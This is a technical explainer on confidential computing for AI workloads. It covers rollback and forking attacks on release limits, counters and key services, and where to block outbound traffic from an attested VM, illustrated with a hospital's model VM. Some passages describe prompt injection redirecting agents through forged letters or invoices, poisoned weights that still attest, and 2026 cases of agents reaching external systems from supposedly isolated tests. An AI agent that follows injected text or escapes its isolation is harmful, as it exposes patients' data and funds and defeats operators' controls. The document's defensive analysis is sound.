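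The method depends on the software that makes the entries, so an attacker who controls the VM during provisioning can leave out the "serving" entry. Extending the register also doesn't erase a key that software has already read into memory, so the agent has to erase it separately.

A restart resets the register to its starting value. This is correct for the current phase, since the VM is booting again. But provisioning is permitted again each time the operator restarts the VM, so the register can't hold a limit that has to last longer than one boot.

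### Old disks and second copies

If the VM records the current phase on its encrypted disk, the record survives a restart, but the operator can roll it back without breaking any encryption. The operator copies the disk on Monday, lets the VM work until Friday, and then restores Monday's copy. The hospital's VM wrote that copy with the right key, so it decrypts properly and passes every integrity check. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects the VM's memory while it runs, and the old data come from storage after a restart.

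*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two attacks of this kind. In a rollback attack, an attacker forces part of a system back to an earlier state. In a forking attack, several copies start from the same valid state, and each behaves as if it were the only one. The operator can fork the hospital's VM by copying its disk and starting both copies. If each copy keeps its own record, neither record includes the other copy's releases.

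Rollback can undo a limit on password attempts or bring back software with a known flaw. It can also undermine differential privacy, which adds random noise to a statistic to limit what anyone can infer about a single person. Suppose the hospital publishes a noisy count of patients with a rare disease. An operator who can restore the state from before the count can repeat it with fresh noise and average the results. Averaging n independent runs divides the typical error by √n, so 100 runs reduce it to a tenth. Eichner and colleagues therefore require proof of the maximum number of times anyone can run an analysis.

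Using a virtual TPM may not prevent rollback, because somebody can restore an older copy of the TPM's contents. *SvTPM* (2019), a design for a virtual TPM protected by Intel's SGX, addresses this problem for the TPM's count of failed password attempts. An attacker who restored the whole TPM would get a new set of guesses, so SvTPM can represent the count with a counter in Intel's management hardware, which restoring the TPM does not affect. The hardware offers only 256 such counters in total.

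### 97 releases used, and a snapshot that says 20

Suppose the provider allows the hospital 100 detailed outputs from the model. Each one lists the probabilities the model gave to alternative words, which helps the hospital investigate doubtful summaries but would also help someone copy the model. The VM has released 97 of them. The operator then restores a snapshot of the VM's disk taken when the count was 20.

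| Where the count is kept | Count after the restore | Further releases possible | Possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the VM's disk | 20 | 80 | 177, and more after another restore |
| In an external service | 97 | 3 | 100 |

Forking lets the operator exceed the release limit even without an old snapshot. If the operator copies the current disk, which correctly records 97 releases, and starts n copies, each copy allows three more. The total is then 97 + 3n releases, or 127 for ten copies.

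If an external service keeps the count, the VM requests permission from it before every release. The service checks that the count is below 100 and adds one in a single indivisible step, because otherwise two simultaneous requests could both read 99 and both succeed. The service must also save the new count before it replies. If the VM then crashes before releasing the output, the hospital loses one permission. If the VM released the output before the service saved the count, a crash in between would leave that release uncounted, and an operator could cause such crashes deliberately.

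### Counters, counter services and ledgers

A monotonic counter is a number that can go up but not down. *CRISP* (2024) lists hardware counters in some SGX processors, in TPMs and in a protected area of eMMC flash memory. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) explains the usual method, in which software increases the counter and saves the new value with its state as a version number. If the operator restores an old copy of the hospital's disk, the VM finds version 20 on the disk and 97 in the counter, and stops.

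A crash without any attack can cause the same mismatch. If the power fails after the VM increases the counter to 97 but before it saves its state, the disk still holds version 96, and a strict check rejects it. Accepting a disk one version behind avoids this, but it also lets an attacker roll the state back one version undetected.

Hardware counters are also slow. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured an average of 60 milliseconds per SGX counter increment. In its tests, a simulated counter with that delay limited a service to about 12 operations per second. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reached 13 increments per second with real counters. That rate is fast enough for 100 special outputs, but too slow for a service that updates a counter for every word it generates. TPM counters also wear out quickly,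 according to CRISP.

A counter on one server can't protect against a copy of the VM on another, and the counter also has to move with the VM. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* describes TALOS, a migration system that includes counter values in the state it transfers. If the destination doesn't load them correctly, the migration stops.

*Trust Management as a Service* reduces the load on the hardware by having one service track the storage state of protected programs, so only that service needs a hardware counter. Whenever a program synchronises or closes its files, it sends the service a fingerprint of its storage. If someone restores an older copy of the disk, the service can detect it because the fingerprint does not match the latest one.

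*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) replaces the hardware counter with processors on several machines that help each other keep track of the latest state. The paper shows that an attacker can break the system's integrity only by resetting all the participating machines to their initial state. CRISP gives latencies of between 1 and about 15 milliseconds for ROTE with four servers. Eichner and colleagues mention Narrator, which preserves the continuity of a program's state through a distributed system similar to ROTE or Nimble.

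*Trust Management as a Service* judges ROTE less robust than a hardware counter because ROTE keeps its counters in the machines' memory. How much this matters depends on who owns the machines. If they are all in the operator's data centre, the operator can reset the whole group by switching them all off at once. The operator can't do this alone if the hospital and the model provider each run one of the machines.

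Another approach is to detect an attack rather than prevent it. The collective-memory method in the 2017 paper ran 96 to 2,063 times as fast as the simulated counter, but according to the paper, a hardware counter detects rollback immediately. Despite its speed, the method is a poor fit for the hospital's limit of 100, because the provider can't recall an extra output after discovering the attack.

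Limiting the number of running copies also defends against forking. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) does this with leases enforced by TEEs, combined with rollback detection. The operator could pause the hospital's VM until its lease expired, start a second copy and then resume the first, so the first copy has to check its lease again before it releases anything.

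A ledger records individual uses as well as a number, so it can apply different limits to different data. If it also holds the keys, it can withhold a key when a limit is reached. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework keeps such a ledger on a group of TEEs, with signed records that can identify a misbehaving machine, but its users have to trust the consortium that governs it.

| Mechanism | What the hospital has to trust | What can go wrong |
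|---|---|---|
| Hardware counter | The chip that holds it, and the measured code that checks it | The counter stays behind when the VM moves, or does not cover a second copy elsewhere |
| ROTE | The TEEs in the group, and that nobody resets all of them | One operator controls every machine |
| Ledger that holds the keys | The TEEs and code that run it, and whoever may change its rules | A flaw exposes the keys, or the group fails and the keys are lost |

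### Reserving ten permissions at a time

The VM can contact the service less often by reserving permissions in blocks. The service increases its count by 10 and gives the VM 10 permissions, which the VM keeps in memory and uses one by one. The VM requests another block only when none are left.

| Event | Reserved, according to the service | Left in the VM's memory | Released so far |
|---|---|---|---|
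| The VM reserves its first block | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| It has used nine blocks | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| It reserves the tenth block | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| It releases seven more outputs | 100 | 3 | 97 |
| It crashes | 100 | 0 | 97 |
| The operator restores the snapshot that says 20 | 100 | 0 | 97 |
| The VM asks for another block | 100, request refused | 0 | 97 |

The crash wastes three permissions. The worst case is a crash immediately after a reservation, which wastes all 10. If this happened to the last block, the hospital would end with 90 releases. After c crashes, the hospital has lost at most 10c permissions.

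The total number of outputs released can't exceed 100, however many crashes there are. Let R be the number of permissions reserved and U the number of outputs released. Every release uses up one reserved permission, and the service never issues the same permission twice, so U ≤ R. The service refuses any request that would take R above 100, so U ≤ R ≤ 100. The same argument covers forking, because two copies of the VM get different blocks of permissions or none.

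The proof assumes that unused permissions exist only in the memory of one running VM. If the VM saved them to disk, the operator could restore them. A saved image of the VM's memory would also contain them, so the launch policy should forbid migration or any other feature that makes such an image, unless the transfer destroys the original.

Requesting permissions in blocks of 10 takes a tenth as many messages as requesting each one separately, but it also delays retirement. If the provider retires the VM while it has 10 permissions in memory, the VM can still make up to 10 releases unless it checks with the service first.

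### Das's extraction state

*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a similar record to limit how much information about a model leaves a protected system. The September draft calls this record "extraction state". It can be a counter, a quota or another protected record, provided that restoring an old VM can't recreate permissions already used.

In Das's example, which has the same limit, a business partner may obtain 100 detailed probability outputs from a model on a confidential GPU cluster. When the partner requests the hundredth, the system computes the output but keeps it inside the protected environment. A validator checks the model, the destination, the policy and the current count, then atomically raises the count from 99 to 100 and authorises that one output. The model may still compute an answer to the next request, but the validator does not authorise its release. Restoring a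 snapshot with a count of 20 does not allow further releases, because the protected count is still 100.

This differs from the signed receipts Tsyrulnikov proposes. An auditor can detect a missing receipt from a gap in the sequence numbers, but only after the output has left. Das wants the check done before the output is released, with a failed check blocking the release.

Das accepts that writing to permanent storage for every word would be impractical. The draft permits batches with fixed limits and lets several accelerators share one budget if each gets a separate part. The blocks of 10 would fit both rules. Das also considers a crash after the reservation but before anyone can tell whether the output was released. Restoring the permission could allow a second release, while always cancelling it could deny the partner outputs it is entitled to. Das lists possible remedies, including reservation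 numbers and acknowledgements, and leaves the choice to later specifications.

The draft leaves most of the engineering undone. It defines no protocol or message format and has no demonstrated deployment. It is an individual submission by an independent inventor and expires on 10 March 2027. It states clearly what a release limit has to survive, but provides no evidence about the cost or reliability of a working system.

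### Google's key service

Google runs a production system that keeps keys and usage records together. It collects encrypted data from phones and computes statistics or trains models on that data in TEEs. Eichner and colleagues called the system's central component a ledger. Google's later papers call it a key management service and its records "pipeline state".

Each phone attaches an access policy to its data before uploading it. The policy lists which programs may process the data, in what order, and how many times. In an example from Eichner and colleagues, one program selects data and a second sums it with a set amount of noise, and each may read the data once. The phone checks only the key service's attestation, and the key service checks the other programs on the phone's behalf.

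Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe how a result gets out:

1. A program in a TEE attests to the key service and asks for the key to its input.
2. The service compares the program with the access policy and releases the key if they match.
3. The program processes the data and encrypts its result, so the operator can't read it yet.
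4. Software outside the TEEs asks the service to update the pipeline state.
5. The service records the use and, in exchange, releases the key to the result.

If two copies of a program start from the same state and both finish their work, only one can update the state, because the other's request refers to a version that is no longer current. Forking therefore wastes computing time without producing a second readable result. A crash before step 4 doesn't use up a permission, unlike a crash with reserved blocks, because the service records the use only when it makes the result readable. The hospital could handle its detailed outputs this way if it could wait for the service before reading each one.

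The operator might instead try to wipe the usage records by restarting the service. This fails because the service keeps the records and the decryption keys in the same database, in the memory of a group of TEEs. Restarting the whole group destroys both, so nobody can read the uploaded data any more. In the hospital's case, an operator who wiped the count of 97 would also wipe the model key. The provider would have to supply the key again, and should restore the count first.

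Replication lets the service survive the failure of individual machines. The group uses Raft, a protocol by which several servers agree on a single sequence of updates. Eichner and colleagues chose ordinary servers with TEEs over specialised hardware because they are easier to obtain and outsiders can verify them. But the machines replicate the keys along with the records, so an attacker who can read one machine's memory may get the keys without changing any record. The original design did not cover physical attacks or side channels, and Cheu and colleagues say that their system still does not protect against side-channel leaks.

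Expiry dates are weaker than use limits in this system because a TEE has no trustworthy clock of its own. The service records the latest time it has received and never moves it back, but the operator supplies that time. After phones have uploaded their data, the operator could slow the clock and keep the keys usable for longer than promised. If the hospital wants its VM to retire on a certain date, it should have the broker act on a signed order or a use limit, or get the time from a source the operator doesn't control.

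The deployment by Cheu and colleagues is good evidence that a key service can enforce use limits at scale. It provides little evidence about confidential GPUs, because their system ran its language model with software designed for CPUs, and they listed support for accelerators as future work.

### Rolling back on purpose

Administrators also restore old states to recover from failures, so a system that refuses every old state is hard to operate. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google permits some restores and refuses others when it trains models for its Android keyboard.

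In one example, a program trains a model for 1,000 rounds. It saves encrypted recovery data after every round and publishes a version of the model after every tenth. If the program fails during round 206, a new TEE may continue from the data saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It may not go back to the data from round 199, because the program would then repeat round 200 and publish a second version of that round's model with different noise. Anyone who had both versions could learn more about the training data than the privacy guarantee allows.

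The key service prevents the program from publishing the same round twice. It stores a reference to the recovery data for the latest published model, and updates that reference in the same atomic step that permits publication. The program can still lose private work and repeat it.

*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner et al., 2025) criticises earlier protections for treating every rollback as an attack, which rules out recovery from corrupted data or a faulty configuration. Its framework, Rebound, allows rollbacks that a policy authorises and still protects against all others.

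Suppose an update damages the hospital's VM after 97 detailed outputs, and the operator has to restore last week's disk. The hospital can approve that particular disk after checking that it doesn't bring back software with a known flaw. The VM gets its old settings back, but the broker still has 97 releases on record and permits three more.

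## Why does a valid attestation not authorise all outbound traffic?

The limit of 100 detailed outputs covers only one kind of transfer out of the hospital's VM. The VM can also return summaries, write logs and, if the hospital gives the model tools, send messages or payments. The VM's evidence can satisfy a relying party that the hardware is genuine and the software is the approved version, but accepting that evidence does not authorise all of these transfers.

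A valid attestation should not authorise all outbound traffic, because approved code can have flaws and its behaviour depends on inputs that arrive after the measurement. Attestation evidence also describes the system's past state, and whether a transfer should be allowed depends on its details, such as its destination and amount.

### What an approved program can still do

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists problems that the company's confidential containers do not protect against, including vulnerable inference code, a malicious workload image from the model provider, and an application that logs the data it handles. Logging can expose data without an attacker. If a developer leaves detailed logging on in the hospital's summariser, the program writes patient records to a log server. The measurement still matches because the logging code was in the image that everybody approved.

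The weights can also be at fault. Forough and colleagues point out that a model poisoned during training will still attest correctly, because attestation identifies the model but doesn't show how it was made.

Inputs that arrive after attestation matter more for AI than for most software. In an ordinary service, the developer's code determines which requests the service sends, and the data only fill in the values. In an AI agent, a language model plans steps and calls tools, choosing requests based on the text it has read. A malicious document can therefore redirect the agent without breaking any authentication, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a scanned referral letter could contain an instruction to send the patient's full record to an outside address, and every hash in the attestation evidence would stay the same. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which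 a single e-mail could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data without any action by the user.

A program can work correctly and still lack permission to send particular data. The hospital may allow the VM to send a patient's summary to their family doctor until the patient withdraws consent, but not to send it to the patient's employer or to send summaries for the whole ward. Most of the facts that determine permission don't exist when the VM starts, so the launch measurement can't include them.

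This premise would support the conclusion on its own. Better engineering can reduce flaws and make a model harder to mislead, but a hash can't include consent records created after it was computed.

Evidence can also become outdated. A fresh nonce only partly helps because the signed values may be much older than the signature, as Birkholz and colleagues note. For example, a VM that has been running for a week can produce evidence that is one second old but contains a week-old launch measurement. More frequent attestation can reveal that the host has changed the platform's firmware, but not that a patient has withdrawn consent.

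### A payment between T0 and T6

Das (2026), in *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for GPU, AI Accelerator, DPU, SmartNIC, and Confidential-Computing Infrastructure*, arranges the problem as a timeline from T0 to T6. The draft's main example is an attested AI workload that requests a payment of 50,000 US dollars to "account-B". Suppose the hospital also uses its confidential VM to run an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. The timeline and the payment then fit together like this:

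| Time | Das's event | The hospital's payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The workload's environment attests | The VM and GPU pass every check |
| T1 | The relying party accepts the result | The payment service opens a session with the VM |
| T2 | The workload processes outside data | The agent reads the day's invoices, one of which is forged |
| T3 | The model generates operation A | Pay $100 to account A |
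| T4 | Outside circumstances change | The finance department blocks account B |
| T5 | The model generates operation B | Pay $50,000 to account B |
| T6 | An operation reaches the system that would carry it out | The payment service receives the $50,000 request |

The attestation result from T0 can remain valid throughout. It applies equally to the $100 payment and the $50,000 payment, so the payment service can't use it to tell a good request from a bad one. Attesting again at T6 wouldn't help, because the approved software is still running, even though it has read a forged invoice.

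According to Das, the decision at T6 may depend on the exact operation, its destination and amount, the requested resource, the caller, the tenant, the target, the time, the current policy, the state of the system and the scope of the authorisation. Evidence can cover some of these. The hospital's manifest, for instance, binds the tenant's key and the hash of a policy file at launch. If that policy forbids payments above $10,000 and measured code enforces it, attestation helps stop this payment. But evidence collected at T0 can't contain the block on account B, which dates from T4, or the payment's amount and destination, which first appear at T5.

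Das says that a check at T6 establishes only that a particular operation met the defined conditions, not that the model reasoned correctly. If the agent misreads an invoice and pays an approved supplier $900 instead of $90, the payment may still satisfy every rule.

### A legitimate requester who asks for too much

An outbound transfer can be wrong even without any attack or deception. *Beyond Attestation*, Das's draft on limiting the release of model information, describes a properly authenticated requester who uses a legitimate workload on an attested accelerator. The system can perform the requested computation, but the requester isn't entitled to that quantity or kind of information.

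Suppose a researcher at the hospital logs in with a valid account and asks the VM for summaries of 10,000 patients' records, but the study's ethics approval covers only 200 patients. The login correctly identifies the researcher, the attestation correctly describes the VM, and encryption protects the summaries in transit. The researcher would still receive 9,800 summaries that the approval does not cover.

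Permission may also depend on the kind of information requested. The same researcher may be entitled to summaries but not to embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. Das counts embeddings and detailed probabilities among the outputs that can help somebody imitate a model, so the provider may want stricter rules for them than for ordinary answers. The hospital might approve a request for embeddings that the provider would refuse.

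This case is difficult because it has none of the usual warning signs, such as a changed measurement, a stolen password or an exploited flaw. To refuse the request, the service has to check it against what the ethics approval and the provider's contract allow and, where a limit is cumulative, against what the researcher has already received. Attesting the researcher's own computer would show that the request came from an approved machine, but not whether it was within those limits.

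### RFC 9334 already allows for authorisation

One could object that nobody claims a valid attestation authorises all outbound traffic. The RFC by Birkholz and colleagues explicitly lists authorisation as one of the decisions that a relying party may base on attestation results. One of its use cases is a power grid or chemical plant that accepts commands only from requesters that comply with its policy. A payment service could likewise check the amount and destination as well as the attestation result, refuse the $50,000 payment, and still follow the RFC.

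Das concedes this in the draft, which says that a relying party "can absolutely decide" whether to allow an operation. The previous version, *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads* (Das, 2026), had already rejected the reading that attestation results can't support authorisation. Das also accepts that existing credentials could authorise an operation. For example, a service could accept an access token from OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to a service, if the token covers only one exact operation and the service checks it against the request.

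The rest of the claim is that the operation that takes effect must be the one the relying party authorised. In another of Das's examples, authority to transfer 100 to account A must not become authority to transfer 100,000 to account B. If the relying party approves the smaller transfer and faulty software then changes the request on its way to the bank, the wrong payment goes through even though the relying party's decision was correct. RFC 9334 describes that decision but doesn't specify how to tie it to one request.

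An approval can also become outdated without any change to the request. If the relying party approves a payment to account B just before the finance department blocks the account, the bank receives the same request that was approved, but the payment is no longer permitted. Das therefore suggests rechecking such conditions in the same step that carries out the operation.

The argument also applies to the simplest attestation policy, which Birkholz and colleagues say might give an attested system full access to whatever the relying party guards. Das shows the danger with two requests in one session. The first lists a company's cloud machines, and the second deletes a machine called "production-47". The attestation result is equally valid for both, so a relying party that decides only once, when the session opens, allows both.

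Birkholz and colleagues would probably agree. In their example, a company admits only its own laptops, so a successful appraisal is not enough for admission. Das reports that the IETF's workload identity architecture similarly states that authenticating a workload isn't enough to determine which actions it may perform.

Das's claim is therefore sound engineering advice, but it doesn't identify a defect in remote attestation, and Das doesn't say it does. The draft is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted. Das also discloses pending patent applications on the broader architecture, and so has an interest in presenting it as distinct from ordinary authorisation.

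### When a measurement does settle where data can go

Some programs can't send data to the wrong place, whatever input they receive. For such a program, a valid attestation does support a conclusion about outbound traffic.

Let R be the set of all transfers a program could make on any input, and let A(t) be the set of transfers permitted at time t. Attestation shows which program is running, and a review of its source code shows what R contains. If R lies within A(t) for as long as the program runs, every transfer it makes is permitted, whatever inputs arrive after the measurement.

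This works only if the program meets three conditions. It must be small enough for reviewers to determine R with confidence, since an exploitable flaw would make the real R larger than the one they found. Its source must be public, or at least open to the parties concerned, and they must be able to reproduce the build and match it to the measurement. It must also have no general network access, because otherwise R would include transfers to almost any address.

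A simple classifier could meet all three. Suppose it labels each radiology report "urgent" or "routine" and can reply only over the connection on which the report arrived. The content of each answer carries at most one bit of information, even if somebody has poisoned the model. Other AI workloads fit less well:

| Workload | What it could send | What attestation and code review can establish |
|---|---|---|
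| Classifier that only replies | One of a few labels, to the requester | Destination and amount of information |
| Summariser or embedding service that only replies | Any text or numbers up to a size limit, to the requester | Destination and maximum size, but not suitable content |
| Summariser that searches one outside database | Replies, and queries that may contain patient data | The two destinations |
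| Agent with general e-mail, web or payment tools | Almost anything, to almost anyone | Little more than which tools it has |

The hospital's summariser belongs in the second row as long as it has no tools. The conclusion about its destination doesn't require public weights, because the weights affect the wording of a summary but can't open a network connection unless other software treats the model's output as a command. The result still depends on A(t), which can change. If a doctor leaves the hospital but keeps a working login, sending a summary back to that doctor is no longer permitted.

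Cohere's *Security Model* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a commercial service that runs inference in a confidential VM with an attested NVIDIA GPU. Cohere, an AI developer, publishes much of what such a review would need. The container images and the policy that governs them are open source, and the VM image comes from a reproducible build that outsiders can audit. But the trusted computing base still includes a whole VM image, along with closed-source firmware from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform. Cohere describes this set as small, which is fair compared with a conventional cloud service, but it is still more than one person could check line by line. Publishing this material also doesn't show that the VM has no other outbound connections. A reviewer would have to establish that from the code and the network settings.

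Tool-using agents fail the test because their purpose is to choose among many possible actions. A reviewer can study the payment agent's code and conclude that it may pay any amount to any account. That describes R accurately but doesn't justify approving a particular payment. Forough and colleagues explain that the limits on what an agent may do often exist only in natural language, in its standing instructions, the user's request and the conversation so far. A model can't reliably distinguish a genuine instruction from one that an attacker has inserted. If one agent delegates to another, which then calls a tool, no standard mechanism proves that the final action stayed within what the user authorised.

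They also cite an experiment on agents without run-time isolation in which over 75% of maliciously crafted shell commands ran successfully. The figure does not apply to agents with good isolation, but it suggests that an agent's own judgement is a poor substitute for isolation.

In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which agents reached external systems from tests that were supposed to be isolated. These cases concern network isolation rather than confidential computing, but they show that an agent's approved purpose does not reliably predict where its traffic will go.

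Restricting an agent's tools makes R smaller. If the payment tool can pay only accounts on a fixed list, the reviewers can rule out every other account. Their conclusion depends on the component that enforces the list, so either the evidence has to cover that component or the hospital has to trust whoever runs it.

### Hidden from the operator's inspection too

Many organisations inspect outgoing traffic for confidential data. To do this, a gateway has to read the traffic, either before encryption or by decrypting it on the way. The obvious place for the hospital VM's gateway is the operator's network, but the hospital chose a confidential VM to keep the operator from reading its records. The gateway can't distinguish a stolen record from a legitimate summary without the decryption keys, but giving it those keys would let the operator read the records.

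Cohere designed its service so that neither the cloud provider nor Cohere's own staff can read prompts or responses. The client encrypts each request to a key generated inside the TEE, so the load balancer carries only ciphertext. Staff therefore can't check prompts or responses for leaked data or misuse.

The operator can still see some metadata. Cohere lists the timing and size of messages and the name of the model among the things its encryption doesn't hide. This metadata can reveal a large theft more easily than a small one. Copying the hospital's 100 GB model all at once would produce conspicuous traffic, though copying 1 GB a day for 100 days would attract less attention. A 5 KB patient record could pass as an ordinary answer.

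The operator can also filter traffic by destination without reading its content, but MITRE cautions that this leaves the permitted channels open. If the approved list includes a public storage service, an attacker can open an account there and have the compromised program upload records to it, which the operator sees as encrypted traffic to an approved address.

Under NVIDIA's division of responsibilities, the data owner, here the hospital, sets the rules for egress, logs and retention. The platform operator runs the network and must keep sensitive content out of its logs. NVIDIA also doesn't trust the hospital with the unencrypted weights, the model provider with the hospital's data stores, or the operator with the weights or the VM's decrypted memory. A compromised VM might send out patient records, parts of the model, or both, so under these rules none of the three parties can be allowed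 to read all of its outgoing messages.

Measured software inside the VM could inspect messages before encrypting them, and the hospital and the provider could both review that software. This would keep the content from the operator, but the software's reports are also outbound transfers. A report containing only "blocked" reveals very little, but one that quotes the suspicious text so that the operator's security staff can investigate may give them the patient record that the VM was supposed to hide.

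## How can outbound traffic be restricted?

Restricting what the hospital's VM sends out requires an enforcement point, which is a component that can stop a message before it takes effect. A policy file that no program applies doesn't qualify, nor does a log that records the transfer afterwards. Das lists more than a dozen possible enforcement points, from the operating system's kernel to a payment processor. They differ in what they can read, who controls them and how easily a message can bypass them.

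### Six places to block a message

| Enforcement point | What it can see | Who has to trust it | Routes around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network at all, as in AWS Nitro Enclaves | Nothing; there is one local channel to the VM that started the enclave | The tenant, who has to trust Amazon's hardware and hypervisor | Whatever the VM at the other end passes on |
| A more privileged layer inside the confidential VM | Unencrypted requests, including the details of a tool call | The hospital and the model provider, who can check its measurement | A flaw in the layer, or a device the workload can reach directly |
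| The host's firewall | Addresses, sizes and timing | The hospital and the provider, who have to take the operator's word for its rules | Permitted destinations, and memory shared with the host |
| A separate attested gateway | Unencrypted requests, if the encrypted connection ends there | The hospital and the provider, who can check its evidence | Any network route that avoids the gateway |
| A network card with its own processor | Addresses, sizes and timing, or content if the encrypted connection ends on the card | The hospital and the provider, who have to trust its maker and administrator | A second card, the management network, and memory shared with the host |
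| The receiving service | The whole request, and the service's own current records | Its owner, and anyone its actions affect | Every other service |

The host's firewall is the easiest control to add, since most operators already run one. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* lists the firewall rules and permitted outbound endpoints among the details to record for each deployment. As long as the operator is honest, the firewall stops a hijacked summariser from contacting an unlisted address.

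A gateway or network card can't stop a summariser from leaking a patient record to the operator through shared memory, because no packet crosses the network. A confidential VM shares some memory with the host, such as the bounce buffers, and a program that controls the VM's kernel can copy the record there unencrypted. Only a layer inside the VM can block this leak, by keeping the workload away from shared memory.

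A gateway in its own confidential VM can inspect outbound messages without showing them to the operator. But the host controls where packets go, so a malicious host can help a compromised workload bypass the gateway. A payment service can protect itself by refusing any request that the gateway has not signed, but this does not stop the workload from sending data to an attacker's server, which would accept it without a signature.

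A network card with its own processor, known as a DPU or SmartNIC, keeps outbound traffic rules off the host's main processor, so malware in the host's operating system can't easily change them. Das suggests using such a card for operators who want to separate enforcement from the application. However, the card has to decrypt a message to inspect its content, and the operator owns the card.

The receiving service has the best information because it can read the request and check whether the finance department blocked account B a minute ago. But it can only protect itself, so it can't stop patient records from being sent somewhere else.

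### Programs that only reply

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves take the strictest approach. A customer sets aside some of a VM's processor cores and memory as an enclave, which has no network connection, no permanent storage and no way to log in. It can exchange data only with the VM that started it, over a local channel. To fetch a key, the enclave encrypts a request to Amazon's key service, and the VM forwards it but cannot read it.

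The restriction therefore depends on what the forwarding program in that VM lets through. If it forwards everything, an enclave with no network connection of its own can still reach the whole internet. If it forwards only to the key service and the client, it acts as a firewall and, like a firewall, cannot read encrypted content. The enclaves also have no GPU, so they suit a small classifier better than the hospital's summariser.

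All of this assumes that the code inside is not intended to be malicious. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) addresses a harder case, in which a user sends secret data to a program that may be designed to steal it. Ryoan runs each program in an SGX enclave together with a sandbox based on Google's Native Client. The user attests and trusts the sandbox and does not need to review the program's code, so the program's owner can keep that code secret.

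Ryoan lets a program read one request, process it and return one result. While the program has the user's data, Ryoan's sandbox stops it from opening connections or writing files outside the enclave. Afterwards, the sandbox resets the program so it can't save one user's data and include them in the next user's answer. Ryoan also sets the output size based only on the input size, and pads shorter results to that size. Without padding, a program that could choose any length from 1 to 4,096 bytes could convey log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits through the length alone, even if only the user could decrypt the content.

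The hospital's summariser would fit this pattern, since each patient record is a separate request. Using the pattern would also resolve the dispute over who gets to audit the provider's code. But SGX does not cover a GPU, and Ryoan was a prototype for ordinary programs such as e-mail filters and image processing. A version for large models would have to clear everything a request leaves on the GPU without reloading 100 GB of weights each time.

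### How Apple confines outputs

*Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a request-and-reply service that Apple runs in production for AI tasks too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request to the keys of particular servers only if their measurements match a release in a public log. The load balancers in between cannot decrypt the request.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute confines user data mostly by leaving out the usual ways for data to leave a server. Each server deletes a user's data once it has returned the response. It has no remote shell or debugger, even for emergencies, and runs only code that Apple has signed. It also has no general-purpose logging. Only log entries and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* names the program that filters them, splunkloggingd. These logging limits address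 the risk that a developer leaves detailed logging switched on.

Other measures limit the damage if a server retains data by mistake. Each server encrypts its data volume with a random key that it discards at every reboot, and it regularly recycles the memory areas that handle user data. Each phone encrypts its request for only a small set of servers, and the load balancer that proposes the set doesn't know who the user is. An attacker who compromised one server could therefore decrypt only a small share of requests and could not choose which users' requests they were.

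In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, the first time the service had run outside Apple's own data centres. The Google Cloud servers use Intel's TDX, Google's Titan security chip and NVIDIA GPUs, which NVIDIA identifies as Blackwell models. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a dedicated process first parses the network data of each request, and a separate confidential VM, isolated from outside inputs, holds the attested keys. A malicious request that takes over the parser is therefore still outside the VM that holds the keys. The system recycles the shared inference software after a short time.

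Apple also reduces its trust in any single vendor by requiring at least two roots of trust from independent vendors to attest the software of components that an attacker could use to extract user data. It treats the host's software as part of the trusted computing base, subject to the same public inspection as the VM, because it does not want to rely on confidential computing alone to protect against side channels.

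These are Apple's own descriptions, and its descriptions of the Google Cloud version were partly a plan. Apple wrote in June that the service would gradually reach its full set of protections during a summer preview, and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. An auditor's report published by Apple (2026) covers the system that provisions the servers, but only up to 30 April, before the extension.

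In the announcement, Apple lists "agentic tool-use" among the tasks for the new servers but doesn't explain where the tools run or what limits their requests. The existing confinement still works if the server only returns a proposed action for the phone to carry out, but if the server calls outside tools itself, it needs a rule for each of those calls.

### Omega's three privilege levels

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system built to apply such rules. Omega runs many agents in one confidential VM and checks every tool call inside that VM before anything leaves. It uses AMD's SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100.

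SEV-SNP lets a VM divide itself into privilege levels, with level 0 the most powerful. The hardware keeps a table of which level may access each page of memory, so a program at level 2 can't read or change a page reserved for level 0 or 1. Omega uses three levels:

| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted monitor | Measures the boot software, holds a virtual TPM and sets the permissions of the other levels |
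| 1 | Agent platform and orchestrator | Starts agents, applies policies, and controls storage, messages and the secure link to the GPU |
| 2 | Agents and the language-model service | Plans steps, requests tool calls and generates text |

Each agent runs in its own sandbox at level 2 and has no network access. To send anything out, it has to send a request to level 1. If the hospital's payment agent reads a forged invoice and starts following the forger's instructions, it can't switch off the policy check or open its own connection. The language model runs in a separate sandbox, so the agent can get answers from it but can't read the weights.

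The policy is applied by Level 1, a sizable layer consisting of Linux and an orchestrator written in Python. An attacker who compromised either could bypass the check. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks, side channels and denial of service from their threat model.

### One identity from several parties

An agent's behaviour depends on software from several companies. One supplies the model, another writes the agent and perhaps a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises the model), and the user adds a policy. Omega combines their measurements in what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation:

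1. AMD's hardware measures the trusted monitor at launch. The firmware and the platform's kernel load next, and the boot continues only if their measurements match the values stored in the monitor.
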